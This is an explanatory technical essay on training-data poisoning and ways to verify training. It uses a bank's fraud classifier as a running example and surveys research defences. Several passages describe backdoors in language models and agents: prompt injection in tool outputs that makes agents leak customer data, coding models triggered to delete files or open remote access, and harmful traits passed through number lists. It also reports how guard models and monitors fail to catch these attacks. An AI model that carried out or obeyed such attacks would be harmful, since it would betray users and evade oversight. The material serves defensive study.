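The prototype doesn't check whether each batch of rows belongs to the agreed dataset, which is a more serious gap for the bank. The contractor could record a batch containing the purchases of 613.70, train on it correctly and pass every replay. The full design closes this gap with a Merkle root of the dataset. Until somebody implements that check, the bank's auditor should compare the replayed rows with the bank's own table and count them to make sure none are missing.

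### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who replays training has to see the data and the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the trainer convince a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. It works roughly as follows:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and weights. These are short fingerprints that hide the contents but prevent the trainer from changing them later.
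2. Software rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime.
3. The trainer computes every intermediate value and proves that all of them satisfy the equations. Matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the verifier supplies a random number, so a false sum has almost no chance of passing.
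4. The verifier checks the finished proof, usually in seconds or less.

This arithmetic is exact, so an attacker cannot hide poisoning within a numerical tolerance. However, producing the proof is a heavy workload for the trainer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step. Early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 system Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

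The largest models whose training steps have been proved now have 13 billion parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reached that size by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that it takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on one GPU for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model also allocates 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

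*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof for the whole run that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues list the size of its base model as unreported, so the two speeds aren't comparable. Their survey includes no proof of a large language model's complete initial training.

Despite its title, zkLLMPoT proves a finished model's score on test texts, not how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the texts, and the trainer then proves the score. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had been trained. A backdoored model can pass with a genuine score unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the texts.

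A proof of training covers only the conditions written into its equations. These must require every batch to come from the committed dataset and every row to appear as often as agreed, or the contractor can still add or omit rows. Some of these systems build their commitments on elliptic curves, which the weaknesses reported in December 2026 may affect. A contractor who could break a commitment could substitute other data afterward. Hash-based commitments avoid that risk.

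Keeping the data private also prevents the verifier from checking it for poison. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, partly addresses this by letting an auditor ask a question about the hidden dataset and get an answer with a proof that it is correct. The bank could ask how many rows have the amount 613.70, but it would know to ask only if it already suspected that amount.

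### A malicious program with a valid proof

The contractor could instead leave the bank's table alone and hide the attack in the training program, which would hash the table and then create the 300 purchases in memory. If the bank has approved this program without reading it closely, attested hardware will report the expected measurement, the correct table and the resulting model. The hardware's isolation will even protect the malicious code from interference. An auditor who replays the training with the contractor's program will get the same poisoned weights, bit for bit.

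The attack fails if the auditor writes their own program based on the agreed description of the training, because that program's results won't match. For the same reason, it fails against a zero-knowledge proof whose equations the verifier wrote or reviewed. With attested hardware, somebody has to review the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the build has the expected measurement.

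| Approach | What the verifier relies on | Reported cost | Small poisoned addition | Malicious training program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | The chip maker, and hardware without exploitable flaws | Under 8% in Atlas's small tests | Detected if the program hashes everything it trains on | Missed unless somebody reviews the program |
| Replay with a tolerance | Access to the data, and cheating large enough to notice | 1.3% for the statistical checks, plus any retraining | Probably missed | Missed if the auditor runs the same program |
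| Exact replay | Access to the data, and reproducible software | 13% to 50% slower for ReplayAudit's 7-billion-parameter model, about 5 times slower for OPEN-1B, plus the audit | Detected if the auditor replays an affected step and checks its rows against the dataset | Missed if the auditor runs the same program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography, and complete equations | About 1,000 times the training step for VeriLoRA | Detected if the equations tie every batch to the dataset | Detected if the verifier controls the equations |

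For its own classifier, the bank should repeat the whole training run with a program that the contractor didn't write. If it pays for fine-tuning a language model, exact replay is probably the best choice, provided that the auditor may see the data. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps is short enough to replay in full, so the check doesn't depend on chance. Attested hardware makes more sense when the data must stay private and the run is too long for a zero-knowledge proof.

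## Unaltered data that still do harm

Suppose the bank has used every control described so far. The payment processor signed the export, all the hashes match, and an auditor has replayed the training and got the same weights. The table can still contain the fraud ring's several hundred purchases of 613.70, which poison the training data even though nobody altered those rows. The processor did send them, and the provenance record correctly traces them to real payments.

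To find such rows, the bank has to examine their content, compare their sources or measure what they do to a model. These methods are all less clear-cut than comparing two hashes. They raise false alarms and miss some poisoned rows, so the bank has to decide how many good rows it will give up to remove a bad one.

### What content checks can catch

A schema is a written description of what a table may contain. For the bank's export, it might require every amount to be a positive number with at most two decimal places, every label to be 0 or 1, and every terminal to be on the register. Range validation adds limits, such as no purchase dated outside the export period. The bank can also set limits for the whole table, and hold back an export if the share of fraud has dropped overnight from 0.4% to 0.1%. These checks catch careless poisoning and bulk edits, such as relabeling a whole month of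 fraud. But they accept 613.70, an ordinary price, and would miss the corrupt investigator's four changed labels.

Outlier removal discards rows that lie far from the others. The simplest version finds the average row of each class and drops the rows farthest from it. Other versions measure the distance to a row's nearest neighbours, or train a model and drop the rows it fits worst. Outlier removal works against an attacker who plants a few extreme values to distort the model. It works poorly on fraud data because frauds are also rare and unusual. A filter that drops the strangest 1% of rows could remove most of the fraud, which is what an attacker would want. Filtering each class separately helps, but it may still remove a new kind of fraud, which first appears as a few unusual rows.

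Duplicate checks find exact copies by hash and near copies by comparing fields or fragments of text. They are useful because an attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned rows usually repeats something. Counting purchases by amount would show several hundred at 613.70, where neighbouring prices have two or three. The ring could hide this spike by choosing a popular subscription price such as 9.99, but its purchases would then have to outweigh the genuine frauds at that price.

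Label checks search for rows whose label disagrees with the rest of the data. An analyst splits the table into five parts, trains a model on four, predicts the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until every row has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. A person then reviews the rows where the model confidently predicts a different label. This could well expose the investigator's four labels, since those purchases still resemble fraud in other respects. It would probably fail against the ring, because the ring's purchases are spread over all five parts and each model therefore learns from the other four to treat 613.70 as a sign of a genuine purchase. Even if the software flagged one, an investigator would call the cardholder, who would truthfully say that the payment was genuine.

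Developers of language models also use classifiers to screen documents for abuse, instructions aimed at AI agents, and text so improbable that it is likely to be noise. A noise filter would probably have removed the gibberish documents in the 250-document study. It would not remove a fluent document that pairs a trigger with a plausible but harmful command.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

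In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks designed to get past outlier removal. A nearest-neighbour filter detects isolated rows, so they placed the poisoned rows close together. They then used optimisation to find the rows that would raise the model's error most while still passing the filters.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes attacks that, with 3% poisoned data, raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks got past data filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data. These filters are still worth using because they defeated older attacks that took no account of them. The new attacks assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, which few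 outsiders would. The pipeline's operator would notice such a large rise in error on a test set, but a backdoor need not cause one.

### Traits carried by number lists

Filtering row by row doesn't work if no single row is objectionable. *Homeopathic Learning*, which used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German, built on a discovery that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

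In another experiment, the model that wrote the lists (the teacher) had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the lists before training the second model (the student) on them. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers. The team also asked language models to detect the traits in the lists, but they could not do so reliably.

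The mathematics explains why inspecting the lists does not help. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher has moved a small distance to θ₀ + εv, where v is the direction of its new trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction

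u = εJᵀJv, and so v · u = ε‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at least does not move away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The result covers only one small training step and can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be. It also requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. In the experiments, traits mostly failed to pass between models built on different base models.

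Because of this dependence, provenance records can help where content checks can't. If the record for a synthetic dataset names the model that generated it, a developer can avoid using the dataset to train a related model. Without the record, the developer couldn't tell the owl lists from harmless ones.

### A manipulated environment

Developers often train a small AI agent on recordings of a larger one, again called the teacher. The recordings contain what the teacher saw and did at each step as it used websites or software tools. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Malice in Agentland* that an attacker can poison these recordings without access to the dataset by hiding an instruction in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher obeys it, for example by sending a customer's details to the attacker's server, and the student later learns from the recording. The developer made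 all the files, so their signatures and provenance are genuine.

In a simulation of a shop's customer service, a compliance-logging tool returned such an instruction, which put 200 poisoned samples into a set of 4,000. The trained student model then leaked data in every task where the instruction appeared. In a test on websites, other language models had checked the recordings for quality, but 1,242 of about 54,000 samples still carried the attack, and its success rate was 91.65%.

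Boisvert and colleagues argue that this attack is more than prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent reads. Without this fine-tuning, the attack succeeded only 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites. The training therefore made the agent much more likely to follow the attacker's commands, although a student trained on clean recordings would be a fairer comparison.

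They also poisoned recordings directly, to see how few an attacker needs. In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. On websites, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

Four screening models checked the poisoned data before training. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of malicious actions the model detected, and the second is the share of clean data it wrongly flagged.

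| Screening model | Direct poisoning, websites | Direct poisoning, customer service | Manipulated environment, websites | Manipulated environment, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

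The only good result was on websites, where AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples without a false alarm. That would still leave about 380 poisoned samples, which the team concluded would be enough for the attack to work because 225 had been enough before. This inference is weakened by the fact that the attack only just began to work with 225 samples, and that the team compared counts from two different attacks instead of training a student model on the filtered data. Their case is stronger in customer service, where the most sensitive filter would leave 158 poisoned samples and throw away half the clean data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reacted to the addresses and card numbers that are common in ordinary customer-service records.

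These models check for harmful language, and a request that sends data to a server contains none. A rule allowing only listed destinations would have caught every leak in the tests. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that where outbound traffic is restricted, an attacker could teach the agent to delete data or email it through an approved service. The rule would miss the deletions and possibly the emails.

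Defences applied after training did little better. When the team fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean samples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks. The team attributed these false alarms to the calibration data. GPT-5 mini, which judged each action as the agent took it, caught every attack on websites without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of legitimate actions.

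### Microsoft's work on coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The danger arises in post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or agent. Three of these researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested such an attack in detail.

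The attacker in *Kerkoporta* fine-tunes an open model of 4 or 9 billion parameters on recordings of solved coding tasks, then publishes it for others to download. In the poisoned recordings, a trigger appears in something the agent reads, and the agent responds with a malicious command. Depending on the version, the command deletes the user's working files, sends the attacker everything the user types at the command line, or lets the attacker connect to the machine. Each poisoned recording has a clean twin without the trigger, so the model learns to react to the trigger rather than its surroundings.

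This attack needs many poisoned recordings. With up to 10 per 100 clean ones, it never worked on unfamiliar code repositories. With 25 per 100 it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, and with 50 per 100 in 84% to 95%. At that highest setting, a quarter of the training set is poisoned, counting the clean twins. Hu and colleagues got similar success by poisoning 0.1% of pretraining text, so the share an attacker needs varies greatly with the stage and design of the attack.

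Anyone who had the poisoned dataset could probably find the poison with a text search, because Syros and colleagues had to include passages of model reasoning that mention the trigger and state the malicious command. Without these passages, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger.

But the victim sees only the finished model, not those recordings, and its test scores may even make it look better than a clean model. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but twelve steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards success, raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor survived, with a success rate of 96.2%. The comparison favours the poisoned model because the clean one had not had the extra practice, but a user choosing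 between two downloads would see only the scores. The attacker is also the publisher, so the model's signature would be valid.

### Grouping rows by source

Provenance can reveal a pattern that no single row contains. One purchase of 613.70 is unremarkable, but 300 of them on cards issued in the same week are suspicious. In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM turned this idea into an automatic filter, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Their method needs a set of trusted rows and a provenance record that the attacker can't forge:

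1. Choose one item in the provenance record, such as the device or account, and group the untrusted rows by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted rows and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted rows.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group for good. Then go on to the next one.

The method was tested on simulated devices that supplied data to a support vector machine. In the first test, two compromised devices contributed 200 of 1,000 training rows, each an artificial point with two features. The poisoned rows cut accuracy by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 trusted rows to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to a model trained only on clean rows. The second test used images of handwritten 0s and 4s, and 20 of the 120 training images were poisoned. The method produced a large improvement with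 90 trusted images, while an earlier method that tests rows individually needed 120 to help at all.

The results varied with how much data each device contributed. With 10 rows per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 75.4% with the method and 50.1% without a defence. With 50 rows per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the method lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. A likely reason is that it removes a group whenever leaving it out brings any improvement, however small. It can therefore remove an honest device's data by chance, which discards many good rows when the group is large.

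The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources. In the experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and honest devices sent none. With 100 rows per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised, but it still helped at that level when devices contributed fewer rows. Baracaldo and colleagues treated the sources as independent and left collusion to future work. An attacker who sends mostly good data, or spreads a few bad rows over many accounts, would be much harder to detect.

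They also proposed a version for organisations with no trusted rows. It splits the untrusted data into a training half and a test half, so poison in the test half can hide the harm done by poison in the training half. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training half alone moved the model's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned test half still counted wrong answers as correct. Removing the same source from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. This requires provenance, which links the rows in one half to those in the other.

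Card fraud is one of their examples. A criminal can misreport a transaction but can't change the account it is posted to, so they suggest grouping by account. A bank with a million accounts would have to train about a million models, so it would need broader groups, perhaps by terminal, by investigator or by the week a card was issued. The larger difficulty is that they designed the method for attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. If none of the trusted rows has the amount 613.70, removing the ring's purchases doesn't improve the accuracy the bank measures, so the method leaves them in the training data.

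### From a bad decision back to the data

The search becomes easier once the bank has found a specific mistake by the model. Suppose the bank learns that the model approved a payment of 613.70 that a thief made with a stolen card. It can then look for the training rows that caused that decision, instead of looking for an effect on average accuracy.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave a way to estimate this without retraining. If the bank removed row z from a table of n rows, the model's loss on the stolen-card payment z′, labelled as fraud, would change by about

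(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L is the gradient, or how the loss on a row changes with each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A strongly negative value means the row pushed the model towards its mistake. The estimate is good for simple models such as logistic regression and less reliable for large neural networks. It doesn't apply directly to random forests, whose trees have no gradients.

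*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar incident. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, makes the model forget a group, and checks whether the mistake depends on that group. It rules out the groups that didn't contribute and repeats the process on the rest. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found about 97% or more of the poisoned examples. An investigator needs the exact training data for this, so the bank must still have the snapshot.

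The fraud classifier takes little compute to train, so the bank can retrain it without the rows from certain sources and test the stolen-card payment again. It should remove many sources at a time. If the ring spread 300 purchases over 30 cards, removing one card would leave 290 of them, and the backdoor would probably remain. Testing the cards one by one would then wrongly clear them all. If the bank removes half the cards in the table and the model begins to reject the payment, it can put them back in batches to find out which ones the backdoor depends on.

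### Raising the amount of poison an attacker needs

A bank that can't find every poisoned row can try to make a small number of them harmless. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) measures how much poisoned data a pipeline tolerates, then adjusts its ordinary training settings to raise that amount. Developers already search for the settings that give the best accuracy, so the method adds a second goal to that search without otherwise changing the pipeline.

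To measure the resistance point, an engineer trains models on data with a growing share of poisoned examples and plots how often the backdoor works at each share. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, and the resistance point is the share at which it starts to level off. A simpler definition is the share at which the backdoor reaches half its maximum success rate.

Nobody knows in advance which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the engineer plants one that is unusually easy to learn, a random pattern that covers 5% of the input and always appears with the same label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that realistic backdoors are harder to learn and therefore need more poisoned data. They consider it pointless for an attacker to use a larger pattern, because a patch of that size can fool an image classifier that hasn't been poisoned.

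The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for the settings that give the best accuracy.
2. Measure the resistance point with those settings.
3. Poison the data at twice that level, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and the backdoor's success low.
4. Measure the resistance point again.

If the search software accepts only one goal, it can maximise αA − (1 − α)B, where A is the accuracy on normal data and B is the backdoor's success rate. An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut the backdoor's success by 100 points sets α to 100/103, or about 0.97. The settings include the learning rate, the batch size and label noise (deliberately changing some labels at random). Many of them stop a model from memorising small groups of unusual rows, and a model learns a backdoor from such a group.

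The table gives the results for the easy backdoor. The numbers of poisoned examples follow from the percentages and the sizes of the datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Resistance point before and after | Poisoned examples before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7%, 90.5% | 0.035%, 0.120% | 21, 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8%, 91.4% | 0.031%, 0.121% | 50, 197 |
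| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 89.3%, 86.5% | 0.006%, 0.032% | 3, 16 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 57.9%, 54.6% | 0.004%, 0.010% | 51, 128 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 70.2%, 68.9% | 0.402%, 1.566% | 10, 39 |

On CIFAR-10, the new settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors, raising their resistance points by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. With a single-pixel trigger, the attacker needed about 294 images instead of 97. These gains are useful but won't stop an attacker who can easily add three times as much poison. Raising resistance to the easy backdoor about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42. The two searches also involved training 459 models, which takes 60 to 75 hours on a single GPU for CIFAR-10.

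The loss of accuracy is uneven. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats, because settings that limit the influence of poisoned examples also limit the influence of other rare examples. This matters a great deal to the bank because fraud makes up well under 1% of its rows. A model that approved everything would score above 99% for accuracy and resist every backdoor that needs to be learned. The bank should therefore replace accuracy in the search with a measure such as the number of frauds caught per hundred alerts.

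It should also repeat the measurement as its table grows. The resistance point is a percentage, but in the 250-document study the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. If the same is true of the fraud classifier, doubling the table would not double the number of purchases the ring has to make.

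## How the choice and computation of features creates weaknesses

How many purchases the fraud ring needs depends partly on which features the bank computes. A thief with a stolen card can choose the exact amount and time of a single purchase, but needs several purchases to shift the cardholder's average spending and cannot change the card's age. A dishonest merchant can lower a terminal's risk score by adding genuine purchases. If 4 of the terminal's 40 recent transactions were fraud, the merchant would need 40 more genuine purchases in the same window to halve the score without an investigator's help.

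### Changing a number and changing a real object

Researchers often test attacks by editing the numbers that a model receives. A criminal has to change the purchase, file or message from which software computes those numbers, which is usually harder. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, described the difference formally. Let z be a real object and φ the feature code, so that x = φ(z) are the object's features. An attack on the numbers looks for a change δ that makes the model put x + δ in the class the attacker wants. An attack on the object looks for an edit T, which gives

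φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which change because the edited object must still work. For example, a thief who wants to raise a cardholder's average spending has to make purchases, which also raise the number of purchases that day.

The attacker must be able to make the edit automatically, and the edit must preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person, and survive cleaning steps such as the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on its feature values exists within the same limits. The reverse isn't true, so a model that fails a test on edited feature values may still be safe in practice.

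Attackers can evade an Android malware detector by adding features of harmless apps to malware. Researchers tested this on DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks which permissions, web addresses and program components an app contains. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Their software copied code from harmless apps into malware, behind a condition that is always false but that code analysis can't easily resolve. The malware still works because the added code never runs, but DREBIN treats the new features as signs of a harmless app. Excluding apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed, every altered app evaded the classifier. Most took less than 100 seconds to alter.

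A hardened version of DREBIN spreads its weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. It still failed as completely as the ordinary version. Before any attack, it recognised 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary version.

Monotonic classifiers are a more direct defence. Adding a feature can only raise their malware score, so inserting harmless code doesn't help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues cite earlier work on Windows malware in which this restriction lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms.

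The bank could apply the same idea by requiring that the fraud score never fall as the amount rises. The model could then no longer score 613.70 as safer than 613.69, and the ring's trigger would fail unless smaller payments also passed. However, the model also couldn't learn to score very small payments as riskier than larger ones, and thieves sometimes use very small payments to test a stolen card.

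### One large purchase can rescale all the others

Many models work better when all features have a similar range, so developers scale them. Min-max scaling uses the smallest and largest values in the training data:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

If amounts run from 0 to 100, min-max scaling turns a purchase of 50 into 0.5. If a member of the ring then buys something for 10,000, that becomes the new maximum, the purchase of 50 becomes 0.005, and all ordinary purchases end up between 0 and 0.01. Every hash still matches and the payment processor's signature is valid, because the record entered the data at collection.

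The table compares three ways of scaling. The example data has one purchase at each whole amount from 0 to 100, plus the purchase of 10,000. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list.

| Scaling method | Scaled value of 50, before and after | Distance between scaled 0 and scaled 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the minimum, divide by the range | 0.5, 0.005 | 1, 0.01 |
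| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0, −0.10 | 3.4, 0.10 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | 0, −0.01 | 2, 1.98 |

In a table of ten million rows, a single purchase of 10,000 would hardly affect the mean or the standard deviation. It would move the maximum as far as it would in a small table, so min-max scaling is equally fragile at any table size.

The damage depends on the model. Decision trees split on the order of values, so a random forest retrained on the squeezed scale is nearly the same as before. A logistic regression would need a weight a hundred times larger to give the amount the same influence, so if training penalises large weights, the amount will have little effect on its predictions. The worst case is a nightly job that refits the scaling but doesn't retrain the model. A payment of 90 then reaches the model as 0.009, which represented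 a purchase of less than 1 when the model was trained, and even a random forest gives wrong answers.

Scaling by the median and interquartile range prevents most of this, but the purchase of 10,000 still becomes about 197, which is large enough to distort a linear model. The method also fails when most values are identical, because the interquartile range is then zero. Terminal risk scores would probably have this problem, since most terminals have no recent fraud.

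The bank could instead set a fixed upper limit that doesn't depend on the data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues did this in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015) with a detector for malicious PDF files. The detector's features count keywords in a file's structure, and they capped each count at 20, then divided it by 20. They chose a cap that restricted attackers without reducing accuracy on unpoisoned data. A cap of 100 on card payments would probably reduce accuracy, because the model could no longer tell a payment of 150 from one of 10,000.

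### Poisoning the choice of features

With hundreds of candidate features, developers often let software choose among them. LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all fit a linear model f by minimising

(1/n) Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w),

where w are the weights, Ω is a penalty on large weights and λ sets its strength. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero and so discards those features. Ridge penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks the weights but spreads them over many features. The elastic net mixes the two.

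Xiao and colleagues attacked all three methods on the PDF detector, which had 114 candidate features. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and repeated this with five random samples. To make a poisoned row, their program found the small change to the row's keyword counts that would most raise the model's error, made it, refitted the model and repeated the process.

Adding 75 poisoned rows, which made up 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random rows and flipping their labels did far less damage.

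The choice of features broke down much sooner. The team compared the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using the index

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the number of candidate features and r is the number that appear in both lists. Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only by chance score about 0. For 30 features out of 114, a score of 0 means that about 8 are the same. For LASSO and the elastic net, the index dropped close to 0 with less than 5% poison, which is at most 15 rows.

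The experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that an attacker can scramble the list of selected features. It doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, because it doesn't show that the attacker can put a chosen feature on the list. The training set was also very small for 114 features, which makes any selection method unstable.

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a separate sample of files from the same source, so keeping the training data secret would not have helped much. Secrecy can matter more in theory. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, for some problems, LASSO's selection is very likely to withstand an attacker who can't see the dataset but is highly vulnerable to one who can. An attacker who can see the data can search it for an unstable feature,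 one that a few poisoned rows would add to the list of selected features. A bank has no easy way to know whether its own data contain such a feature.

Ridge resisted the attack best, probably because no single row has much influence on evenly spread weights. All three methods had very low error before the attack, so choosing ridge sacrificed little accuracy here. However, ridge leaves a longer list of features to compute and protect. The bank could also freeze the list and have someone approve each change, but it might then miss a signal of a new kind of fraud.

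### Backdoors built from influential features

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files from services to which anyone can submit. Antivirus programs supply the labels, so an attacker can add files but can't decide how they are labelled. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how to plant a backdoor under these conditions:

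1. Train a model and compute its SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features according to how much each one contributed.
2. Choose the features with the largest total contribution, regardless of direction.
3. Choose a value for each feature, such as a common one that doesn't point strongly to either class. These values together are the trigger.
4. Give harmless files those values and submit them. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless.
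5. Once a company has trained on these files, give malware the same values.

The team tested this on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs described by 2,351 features. They put a trigger of 8 features in 6,000 harmless training samples, 1% of the total. A boosted decision tree classifier then recognised less than 3% of the malware with the trigger, all of which it would otherwise have caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%.

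That attacker could set any feature, but in real Windows programs the team found only 17 that their tool could reliably set. Even when limited to those 17 and able to query the model but not see inside it, an attacker cut detection of triggered malware to 45% on average. The team also altered real programs and ran them in isolation. The harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still behaved maliciously.

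The best defence they tried was an isolation forest, which removes outliers by flagging rows that are easy to separate from the rest. Against an attack that used the 17 features, it removed all 6,000 poisoned samples, along with about 11,500 harmless ones, or nearly 4% of the harmless training data. It worked only when the defenders restricted it to the 32 most important features; on the full set, it found about 1% of the poisoned samples. Another method, based on clustering, discarded more than 93,000 harmless samples and still missed over a third of the poisoned ones.

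The isolation forest found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned samples when Severi and colleagues used a stealthier trigger, which copied a combination of values that already occurred together in harmless files. However, this trigger got only 17% of the malware past the classifier, compared with 44% for the conspicuous one in the same series of tests.

### Newer attacks on malware detectors and tables

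Attackers no longer have to give up so much effectiveness to stay hidden. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values. They also compared poisoning random harmless samples with poisoning harmless ones that resemble malware. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results on EMBER data from 2018 and then 2024, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Success is the share of previously detected malware that gets past the classifier.

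| Values in the trigger | Success, random samples | Success, malware-like samples | Poison found by isolation forest, malware-like samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78%, 16% | 98%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Values at the 95th percentile | 46%, 10% | 94%, 93% | 6%, 29% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 29%, 11% | 79%, 99% | 1%, 10% |
| Values from a typical harmless file | 6%, 3% | 43%, 67% | 0%, 0% |

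The 2024 data resisted random poisoning much better, but that advantage disappeared when the attacker chose malware-like samples, probably because these samples are hard to classify and the classifier relies on the trigger to label them correctly. With the third set of values, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the newer data, and the filter left about 90% of the poison in place. Utomo and colleagues edited only feature values and didn't build working programs, so their success rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with real malware.

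Abandoning engineered features wouldn't necessarily help. *RAMP* (2026) describes a similar attack on detectors that read a program's raw bytes. The attacker first alters a harmless file until the model is less sure that the file is harmless, and then adds the trigger.

Similar attacks work on tabular data. *CatBack* (2025) plants backdoors through the numbers that software assigns to categories, such as merchant type. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, its trigger worked 94% to 99% of the time against XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets. Accuracy on clean rows stayed at about 85%.

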